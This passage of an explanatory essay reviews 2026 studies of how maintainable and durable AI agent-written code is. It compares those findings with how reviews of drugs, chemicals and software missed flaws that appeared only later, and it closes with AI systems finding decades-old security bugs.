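In Orlanski and colleagues' runs, the pass rate on the basic tests fell from 65 percent at the first checkpoint to 36 percent at the last, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own code may have caused these changes, or the later tasks may have been harder. To separate these explanations, researchers have given an agent the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code.

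Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, began with real changes that developers had made to existing software. They emptied the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed all the tests that the original passed. Then the agent attempted the real change on both the original and the rewritten code.

Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four sets of tasks. They did equally well in one and better in three. In the worst case, GLM 4.7 completed 45.2 percent of the changes on human code and 32.0 percent on its own code. The gap averaged about 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for changes that reorganise code.

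Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors helped explain which changes went wrong, while standard measures of length and complexity explained little. For instance, a human version of a function might report an error when a customer's name is missing, while the agent's version accepts the missing name. Both versions pass if no test leaves out the name, but the agent's version causes a failure once a later feature relies on the error message. Unlike the two tax programs, these versions behave differently from the start, so a more thorough test could have told them apart before anyone built on them.

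Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when the code also had to pass every earlier test.

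Agents did worse when extending AI-written code mostly because that code contained ordinary mistakes. In one project, an agent split a text into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty code in the next task and failed that too, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. Two-thirds of the AI-written starting points already failed at least one earlier test. When the AI-written code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code (2.7 points better, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

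This is encouraging for inspection because it suggests that much of the later difficulty comes from latent flaws that tests can find. The agents never saw the tests that would have exposed their mistakes. But Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even in code that had passed its tests, and it isn't clear why the results differ. Pan and colleagues also studied only three changes in a row, typically of about 17 lines each in the developers' versions, so technical debt that accumulates more slowly had little time to build up.

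### A person in charge, and many rounds

The trial with human developers found no clear harm, while the agents' code declined in most runs. These results can both be right, since in the trial a person read the AI's suggestions and decided which to keep. One participant with 30 years of experience had to keep reminding the AI to follow current practice, but found that it usually produced something better when he or she pointed out poor code. Among developers with AI, 72 percent fixed a badly structured block in the search function, compared with 46 percent of those without.

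In SlopCodeBench, nobody read the code between checkpoints, and the standard prompt asked only for a program that met the specification. Erosion was lower under the other prompts, which suggests that agents can write tidier code than they do by default. A developer who insists on tidy code may prevent some of the decline, at least at the start.

The number of rounds also matters. Erosion in the agents' programs grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, about an eighth of the standard deviation across those programs. With 75 developers, Borg and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. If a single round of AI-assisted work had changed completion times by an eighth of a standard deviation, they would very probably have missed it.

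The two studies also measured different things. Borg and colleagues timed people, while Orlanski and colleagues had agents do all the extending and scored the code's structure. An agent may easily cope with a 240-line function that would take a person an afternoon to understand and change. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agent-written code, but decided against it because they would have needed to recruit many developers. In live projects, people already work on agent-written code for months at a time, but nobody assigns it to them at random.

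## AI-written code followed in real projects

An open-source project's repository publicly records each change to the code as a commit, with an author and a date. Many AI coding tools sign their commits, so researchers can identify AI-written code and check what became of it months later. But differences between this code and human-written code may come from which projects use AI or which tasks people give it, rather than from the AI itself.

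### Flaws that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories that five AI assistants wrote or helped write. The researchers ran three static analysis tools, which check code without running it, on the changed files before and after each commit. They counted a warning as an issue introduced by the AI if it appeared only after the commit, on a line that the commit had changed.

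The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3 percent were code smells, 6.0 percent were mistakes that can make a program fail, and 4.7 percent were security weaknesses. About 91 percent of the commits introduced no issues, and the rest introduced an average of 17.5 each.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3 percent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 percent for issues more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones would remain. Developers may fix most issues quickly and rarely return to the rest. However, the age groups are not fully comparable, because the older issues come from earlier tools and partly from different projects.

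In one case Devin, an autonomous coding agent, wrote a call that used an undefined variable, and a developer fixed it 42 days later. In another, from December 2024, Devin wrote a request to an outside service without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the service doesn't answer. The request was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

The study doesn't compare AI code with human code, so it doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people. A fair comparison would run the same checkers on AI and human commits of the same kind, from the same projects and months. Liu and colleagues decided against this because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so many "human" commits would contain AI-written code. Earlier research they cite found that code smells also persist in human-written software. The AI commits removed about 7,000 more smells than they added, but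 they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a cleaner comparison, in which agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, when hidden AI use was not yet a concern.

Liu and colleagues found the issues in their count with automatic checkers, which could have flagged every one of them when the code was committed. The 105,364 surviving issues are therefore mostly latent flaws that nobody looked for or that somebody saw and left alone. A project could refuse any commit that triggers a new warning, but its developers would have to put up with some false alarms, because about 14 percent of the issues in a hand-checked sample were not real problems.

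Some of the security warnings are borderline because they concern code that is harmless now but would become dangerous if a later change passed it untrusted input. Such checkers also don't assess whether a program's overall design will make it hard to extend, so Liu and colleagues could not count bad designs, and a refusal rule would not catch them.

### Projects before and after they adopt Cursor

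He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared whole projects instead of single commits. They studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Teams often save their Cursor settings file in their repository, and the file's date shows roughly when they started using Cursor. The researchers matched 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't.

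Comparing a project before and after adoption isn't enough, because projects also change for other reasons. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines a month before it adopts Cursor and 1,500 afterwards. Over the same months, similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200. The first project gained 500 lines a month, but it would probably have gained 200 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 300. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

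effect = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters).

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Cursor, the adopters would have changed as much as the non-adopters did. Nobody can observe this directly, so He et al. checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before adoption, and found no significant difference. But if a team installed Cursor because it was about to start a large new feature, its output would have jumped anyway, and data from the earlier months wouldn't show this.

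In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but the decline in code quality lasted. On average, warnings from a static checker rose by 30 percent and complexity rose by 42 percent. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, and it goes up when programmers put conditions and loops inside one another.

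Part of this increase came from programs getting bigger. Compared with projects that had grown in a similar way, Cursor projects had no more warnings, but their code was still about 9 percent more complex. He and colleagues also found that complex code slowed later work, but they estimate that complexity would have had to rise several times over to cancel the gain in speed. The added complexity therefore can't explain why the gain disappeared so soon. They think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

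A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. Both problems would tend to make the measured effect too small. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to large companies. The agents of 2024 and early 2025 were also much weaker than today's. The complexity result still matters because it concerns a problem that builds up over months, and the *Echoes of AI* trial, which had a single hand-over, was too short to measure that.

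### How long a line of code lasts

The software analytics company GitClear reported that as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting a growing share of new code within two weeks. This raised the worry that developers accept AI-written code quickly and soon have to replace it. To test this, researchers have followed individual lines of code.

Researchers measure how long each line of code lasts from when developers merge it (accept it into the main version of the program) until a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. A line merged in July and unchanged at the end of December has lasted at least five months, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Leaving out such lines would make code look shorter-lived than it is, because only lines that had already changed would count. Survival analysis includes them and uses the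 minimum time each is known to have lasted. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

The hazard is the chance that a line unchanged today will change tomorrow. The hazard ratio is the hazard for AI-written lines divided by the hazard for human lines, so a ratio below 1 means AI-written lines last longer. If human lines have a hazard of 0.2 percent a day, about 30 percent of them will have changed after 180 days. With a hazard ratio of 0.83, AI-written lines have a hazard of 0.166 percent a day, and about 26 percent of them will have changed over the same period.

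*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found this ratio of 0.83. The study followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before merging. The lines came from 215 repositories that contained both human and agent code, and the study compared human and agent code only within the same repository. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) did a similar study of 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, and also sorted the later changes by purpose.

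| Agent lines compared with human lines | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: any change | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| Only agents that a developer directs | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Only Devin | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.11 |
| Any change, with every line counting equally | 0.91 | 0.69 to 1.20 |
| Xia and Miller: any change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Only changes that correct something | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |

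Developers did not replace agent code significantly sooner than human code in either study. Rahman and colleagues found almost no difference over the two weeks that had worried GitClear, with a ratio of 1.01, and the advantage for agents appeared later.

The advantage Rahman and colleagues found for agents also depended on how they counted. Their main analysis gives each pull request the same weight, however long it is. To explain why, they give an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91 percent if every line counts equally, but 1 percent if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in their own data, the advantage for agents was no longer significant.

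Another weakness is that the agents' pull requests mostly came later in 2025 than the human ones. For code from the same repository and month, the ratio for developer-directed agents was 0.96, but this estimate is imprecise because few months had enough of both kinds of code.

Xia and Miller's overall result obscures a difference in bug fixes, which within 180 days had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. Agent code also triggered 1.5 times as many serious security warnings per line as human code. Most of the gap in bug fixes appeared soon after merging, and the gap then stayed about the same. So most of the extra faults that developers found in agent code showed up early, which is encouraging for teams willing to run new code for a few weeks before relying on it.

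Agent-written lines changed more often, relative to human-written lines, in projects that merged more code without review. The hazard ratio was about 6 percent higher for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that went unreviewed. This fits the idea that review removes latent flaws, but teams that skip review may also skip other precautions. Review and the other project features that Xia and Miller measured explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

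Both comparisons rely on signatures to identify AI-written code, and the signatures are sometimes wrong. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 agent pull requests and found that the agent had made substantial changes in 89 percent, while people had done all the real work in 6 percent. Code counted as human may also contain unsigned AI work, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

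### How the method changes the answer

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether agent code lasts. In November 2026 the same team reanalyzed its data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to test how much the answer depends on the method. They varied choices such as how to follow a line when its file moves, whether to count lines or pull requests, and whether to compare code across projects or only within them. Combining these choices gave 88 analyses, 44 for agents that a developer directs and 44 for Devin.

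For the directed agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, 24 analyses found that their code lasts longer than human code, 19 found no significant difference, and one found that it changes sooner. The size of the advantage varied across analyses.

Devin's result depended much more on the method, and most of all on whether the analysis treated lines as independent. A single commit that reformats a file can change thousands of lines, and an analysis that treats them as independent counts this as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. In one analysis, the interval for Devin's hazard ratio widened from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

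One pull request contained 42 percent of all Devin's lines, and developers had changed few of them. When the researchers kept only code that they could follow for at least eight months, this pull request dropped out along with others, and Devin's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The rise came mostly from losing these pull requests rather than from the longer follow-up. Anyone who asks for longer follow-up of recent code should expect the sample to change in this way, because only the oldest contributions qualify.

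The reanalysis also casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding about corrections. Researchers have to judge from a commit's message whether it fixes a fault. When Rahman and colleagues applied a design like Xia and Miller's to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrections was 0.68 when they sorted the messages mainly by keywords and 1.37 when language models sorted them. Neither result was significant. Xia and Miller's own sorting had agreed very well with human judgement on 100 commits, so their ratio of 1.49 may still be right for the projects they studied. It needs confirmation from other data before anyone applies it to agents in general.

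Results also varied so much between projects that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them. In one repository, developers had changed 17 percent of the directed agents' lines and 93 percent of the human-written lines. In another, they had changed 73 percent of the agents' lines and 1 percent of the human-written ones.

### Quality or neglect

Even a reliable hazard ratio would not show why a line lasted. The line may work well, or it may have survived because nobody uses it, nobody dares to change it, or its fault hasn't caused trouble yet. Devin's request without a time limit has lasted well even though it is a flaw. Code from the online shop that wrote its tax rate into ten pages would also do well in a survival study until the tax changed.

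In their first study, Rahman and colleagues looked for signs that agent code lasted only because its faults surfaced late. If so, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that eventually change agent code than of those that change human code. The share was slightly larger for agent code, at 35.6 percent compared with 32.5 percent. In the reanalysis, after correcting for sorting errors, it was about one in four for both. This is some evidence against a large number of late faults, but it covers only faults that somebody found and fixed within the study period, so a fault that takes three years to appear would not affect either figure.

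Xia and Miller found that commits that tidy up formatting were about half as likely to change lines written by agents as lines written by humans. Agents may format their code properly in the first place. The difference could also point to neglect: developers may spend less time in the parts of a program that agents wrote, which would also give them fewer chances to notice faults there.

To tell whether code survives because it is good or because it is neglected, researchers would need to know how often each line runs and under what conditions. Repositories record changes to code but usually not its use. If a line handles a million payments a day for a year and nobody complains, it is probably sound. A line that runs only when the main database fails may never have run, in which case its survival is hardly evidence of quality.

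People still do most of the upkeep of agent code. In the reanalysis, they made 88 percent of the later commits that changed it. Whether anyone notices a fault that is slow to appear therefore depends a good deal on how closely people read the code.

### A company that doubled its output

Public repositories reveal little about work inside companies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used the internal records of an unnamed software company, covering 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief told staff to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month.

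Developers reached the target in ten months. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 percent of them. Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues again used difference-in-differences, comparing developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The pull requests also got longer, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

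The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with… | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got human approval without comment, both before and after. Fewer got any human review afterward, so approvals without comment made up a larger share of human reviews. The typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews per month as before but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than like reviewers reading every line and finding nothing wrong.

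Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and their data support that.

The data can't rule out faults that take years to appear. Suppose developers merge 10,000 pull requests, spread evenly over ten months, and revert 2 percent of them because something breaks at once. Now suppose weaker review adds a slow fault to one pull request in a hundred, and each of these 100 faults takes five years on average to appear, with a constant hazard. By the end of the ten months, only about eight will have appeared, and the other 92 will still be in the code. Even if developers reverted all eight, the revert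 rate would rise only from 2.00 to 2.08 percent, and nobody would notice.

Faults discovered late may not lead to reverts. After a year, other code depends on the faulty change and would break if it were undone, so developers usually write a new fix. Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower, because this month's reverts mostly undo earlier changes but are divided by a total that includes this month's much larger output.

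A rise in bug fixes could be an early warning. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests per developer had grown to 1.8 times. The company may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have needed more fixing. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to the fault it repaired.

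### Months of data on software that lasts for decades

All these researchers had to work with short follow-up periods, since coding agents came into wide use only in 2025.

| Study | What the researchers followed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Issues in AI-written commits | Under 3 months for half of them, over 9 months for the oldest 5 percent |
| He and colleagues (Cursor) | Projects after adoption | 6 months of monthly estimates |
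| Rahman and colleagues | Lines of merged code | At least 5 months, and over 10 for some |
| Xia and Miller | Lines of merged code | At most 13 months |
| He and colleagues (company) | Bug fixes after a merge | 14 days |

The company's core program dates from 2012, so developers have maintained it for about 14 years, and 13 months is 8 percent of that time. The oldest project in the Cursor study was 17 years old, and some security flaws in widely used software have stayed hidden for more than a decade. If flaws that take five years on average to appear have the same chance of appearing each month, 13 months of use would reveal only about a fifth of them.

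Much of the AI-written code in these studies is also in young software. At the company, AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which was not a significant change. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor were less than 18 months old when the researchers collected their data. Many had probably not yet reached the point where the original developers leave and someone else has to work out why the code was written the way it was.

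## Medicines, chemicals and software that passed review and failed later

Coding agents are too new for anyone to know how their work will hold up over decades, but medicines, chemicals and older software have records that long. People designed these products and other people inspected them, so their records don't show how often AI outputs will fail. They are still the best available guide to how many flaws a serious inspection catches and how long people take to notice the rest.

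### What drug trials stop

Few products are checked more strictly than a new medicine. After tests on cells and animals, researchers begin phase 1, in which they give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2 they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and which side effects are common. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results and can refuse to approve the drug.

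Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail before approval. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, gives the success rates for 2011 to 2020. At those rates, out of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, 520 go on to phase 2, 150 to phase 3 and 87 to the regulator, and 79 win approval. Harrison, in *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015* (2016), attributed 52 percent of phase 2 and 3 failures to drugs that didn't work well enough and 24 percent to safety. If safety explains the same share of all 921 failures, about 220 of every 1,000 drugs fail for safety reasons before approval.

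Far fewer dangerous drugs reach the market. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) followed 528 new substances that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and found that 22 of them, or 4.2 percent, later left the market. At that rate, about three of the 79 approved drugs would later be withdrawn, and trials would stop roughly 70 drugs as unsafe for each of those withdrawals. This estimate combines figures from different countries and periods, and companies often abandon a drug on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban it. The true ratio could be several times lower, but even then it would strongly support inspection before use.

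This supports trials more than expert judgement, though. Of the drugs that entered phase 3, 42 percent went no further, although specialists had studied each one for years and thought it worth an expensive trial. If they had approved drugs on their own judgement at that point, they would have let through dozens that failed in the trials.

### Medicines that got through

Of the 22 drugs that left the Canadian market, 19 left for safety reasons. Two more left because their benefits didn't justify their risks, and the reason for the remaining one is unclear. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, or about three and a half years.

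Lexchin gives several reasons why trials miss harms that are found after a drug is approved. Trials enrol few patients, who resemble one another, and many are short. Researchers also often begin with a preliminary period and drop people who don't take the drug properly or can't tolerate it. By the rule of three, a trial in which no patient suffers a particular harm still can't rule out that the harm occurs rarely.

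Counting only withdrawn drugs misses many whose safety problems emerged after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved quickly on early evidence. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. In most cases it added a warning to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports safety actions on almost the same share of American drugs for rare diseases, none of which left the market permanently.

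| What counts as a failure | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 528 new substances in Canada | 4% |
| Serious safety warning or withdrawal | New substances in Canada (an earlier count by Lexchin) | just under 25% |
| Any safety change to the label | 214 American drugs for rare diseases | 69% |
| Any safety action | 52 fast-approved American cancer drugs | 69% |

Reviewers therefore missed a problem worth telling doctors about in most of these American drugs, but the problem was seldom bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Neither American study compared its drugs with ones approved in the ordinary way, and a fast approval leaves more to find out afterwards. The number of problems found also depends on how hard people look. The FDA later acted on 12 of the 13 cancer drugs for which it had required follow-up studies that included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other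 39.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused harm that was both delayed and diffuse. In 2003, it was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada. In a trial that Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in 2005, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one would hardly have suspected a painkiller.

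In a 2000 trial, more patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. Canada issued a serious warning about rofecoxib in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

### Two delays, and a trick of the calendar

About two and a half years passed between rofecoxib's approval and the Canadian warning, and another two and a half before the drug was withdrawn. In the first kind of delay, nobody knows enough to act, while in the second, people know something but are still arguing, gathering evidence or protecting their sales.

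Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured both delays for withdrawals around the world between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to the first published report of the harm was 8 years, and from launch to the first withdrawal in any country it was 18 years. From report to withdrawal, the median was 6 years. (Medians of different intervals don't have to add up.)

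For drugs launched after 1960, the three medians fall to 4, 10 and 3 years. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the faster reports to better monitoring, which is probably part of the explanation. But newer drugs would appear to fail sooner even if monitoring had not improved, because researchers have had less time to observe them.

Suppose that half of all bad drugs leave the market after 5 years and the other half after 20. A researcher who stops counting in 2013 will see that all the bad drugs from 1960 were withdrawn, after an average of 12.5 years, but will see withdrawals for only half of the bad drugs from 2000, all after 5 years. The average delay will seem to have dropped from 12.5 years to 5, and the share of drugs that fail will seem to have halved, although the drugs are just as dangerous as before.

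The same caution applies to the Canadian record. The share of drugs withdrawn was between 3.9 and 4.4 percent for each five-year period of approvals, but Lexchin had followed some of the latest drugs for less than four years, and more of them may have failed since. Regulators took more than 21 years to withdraw one drug, a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin, over a link to cancer.

Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose harms were first reported early were not withdrawn any faster after those reports. The evidence was often thin, since in 71 percent of cases it consisted of doctors' reports on individual patients. Such reports are good for detecting a striking injury such as sudden liver failure, the most common reason for withdrawal, but bad for detecting an increase in heart attacks. Countries also disagreed about whether to withdraw the same drugs. Only 43 of the 462 products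 left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in a single country.

### A harm in the next generation

From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The women tolerated it well, and their babies would have appeared healthy in a trial that ended at birth.

In 1971, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer described eight young women, most of them teenagers, with a vaginal cancer that was rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. Within months, the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

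The cancer affects only about one exposed daughter in 1,000, but it was easy to notice because it was otherwise so rare. Infertility, a much more common harm, took longer to measure. Hoover and colleagues reported in 2011 that 33 percent of exposed daughters had experienced it by age 45, compared with 16 percent of unexposed women. Infertility has many causes, so no doctor could have traced it to DES from a handful of patients.

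DES had a latent flaw, because the harm came from the drug itself and didn't depend on how many women took it. Its worst effects took about twenty years to appear, so a trial would have had to run that long to detect them, but inspectors had quicker options. By 1939, researchers had found that oestrogens given to pregnant rats could deform the reproductive organs of their young. Rats grow up in a few months, so a study of exposed offspring could have given a serious warning before doctors began to use the drug in pregnancy.

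Doctors also had good reason to stop prescribing DES much sooner. In 1953, Dieckmann and colleagues published a trial with about 1,600 pregnant women and found that DES did not prevent miscarriages. The case for human review assumes that people won't act on an output they can tell is bad, but many doctors went on prescribing DES for another 18 years despite this direct evidence.

### A chemical that passed every test

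In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household when they leaked. Some could also burn. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) solved both problems because they don't burn and are barely toxic at the concentrations found in homes. In 1930, Thomas Midgley, one of the chemists who developed them, demonstrated both properties to an audience by breathing in the vapour of one and using it to blow out a candle.

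Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are safe indoors because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason nothing near the ground breaks them down. Over years they drift into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it becomes free again after destroying each one. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

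Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs damage the ozone layer. By then, the world was making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year for refrigerators, air conditioning, spray cans and foam. Manufacturers objected, correctly, that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one part of Antarctica had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production.

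Inspecting a refrigerator in 1930 could not have revealed that its new refrigerant would damage the ozone layer. The harm depended on scale, since even a thousand leaking appliances do no measurable damage, and nobody yet knew the chemistry needed to predict it. An inspector might have asked where such a stable gas would end up, but not knowing the answer would have been a weak argument against replacing gases that were killing people in their homes.

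The second delay, from warning to treaty, was fairly short. The treaty came 13 years after the forecast and two years after the discovery of ozone loss over Antarctica. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. The damage will last much longer than either delay because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only in the 2060s.

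### Warnings that nobody heeded

CFCs are unusual in that nobody foresaw the problem for so long. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 histories of hazards that governments controlled late, including DES, CFCs and asbestos. In most of them, somebody had raised a credible alarm years or decades before governments acted. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

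A second volume followed in 2013 with about twenty more studies, including one on leaded petrol. Public health scientists warned in 1925 that the fuel would slowly poison people, but drivers in Algeria could still buy it in 2021.

These histories make the warnings look easier to recognise than they were, because the agency picked hazards that had turned out to be real and then looked back for people who had warned about them. Someone reading the same files in 1925 would also have found warnings about products that later proved harmless. To estimate how reliable warnings are, a researcher would have to collect all the warnings from a given year and count how many proved correct.

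In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm, and concluded that only four were false alarms. This is good evidence that regulators rarely act without reason, but weaker evidence about warnings in general, because regulators had presumably ignored many of the least convincing warnings, and those never entered the sample.

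Even so, many of the delays in these histories had little to do with inspection. By 1930, British officials had good evidence that asbestos caused lung disease. Better tests would not have brought them much closer to a ban, because factory owners and their customers had come to depend on the material, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

### How long security flaws stay hidden

Software differs from medicines and CFCs in that reviewers can read the whole product. A security flaw, such as a missing check that lets an attacker crash a computer, is a nearly pure example of a latent flaw because it is present from the day a programmer writes the code.

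GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), which covers open-source code up to September 2020, found that a security flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years. Once people know about it, they typically need only 4.4 weeks to release a fix. GitHub warns that the 218-week figure is probably too high. Security notices often list a flaw as affecting "version X and earlier", and the analysts counted from the oldest version this could include, though the flaw may have been introduced much later.

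Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, avoided programs whose notices regularly had this problem. They studied 201 flaws in three widely used encryption libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use to keep data secret. The median time from the release of a flaw to the release of its fix was 4.18 years. They call such figures lower bounds because undiscovered flaws can't be counted. New medicines seem to fail quickly for the same reason, since their slower failures haven't appeared yet.

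The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 5.4 years between the introduction of a flaw in the kernel and its repair. The figure is rough because the researchers counted a flaw once for each affected version of the kernel and could often only approximate when it had entered the code. Linux developers also define flaws broadly enough to include many ordinary bugs.

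In the study's closer look at 23 changes, most of them large, an operating systems engineer and a security engineer concluded that most of the changes that had introduced flaws were well engineered and had been reviewed by other developers. The problems arose from rare combinations of circumstances. The repairs were usually tiny, with a median of four added lines, so nearly all the difficulty was in detecting and locating the flaws.

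### Old flaws that AI systems found in 2026

In 2026, AI systems became good enough to find flaws that people had missed for decades. The oldest flaw described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets one computer tell another which parts of a message have arrived. The code checked the end of the range that the other computer reported, but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the program would treat one number as both below a certain point and above a higher one. It would then try to write to memory that didn't exist, which would crash the machine.

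Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a software flaw that was 27 years old. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. In 2003 a programmer had used the number 65,535 to mean "nothing here yet" in a table that also held ordinary numbers. This was harmless until 2010, when somebody reorganised the code in a way that let a specially built video make FFmpeg confuse the two meanings. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to let selected companies use the model to search their own software.

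Tests written with the help of AI led Google (2024) to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers fixed twelve flaws, all found by the security company AISLE's AI system. Three dated from 1998 to 2000. The library had already undergone millions of computer hours of automated testing and more than twenty years of audits, according to an account quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

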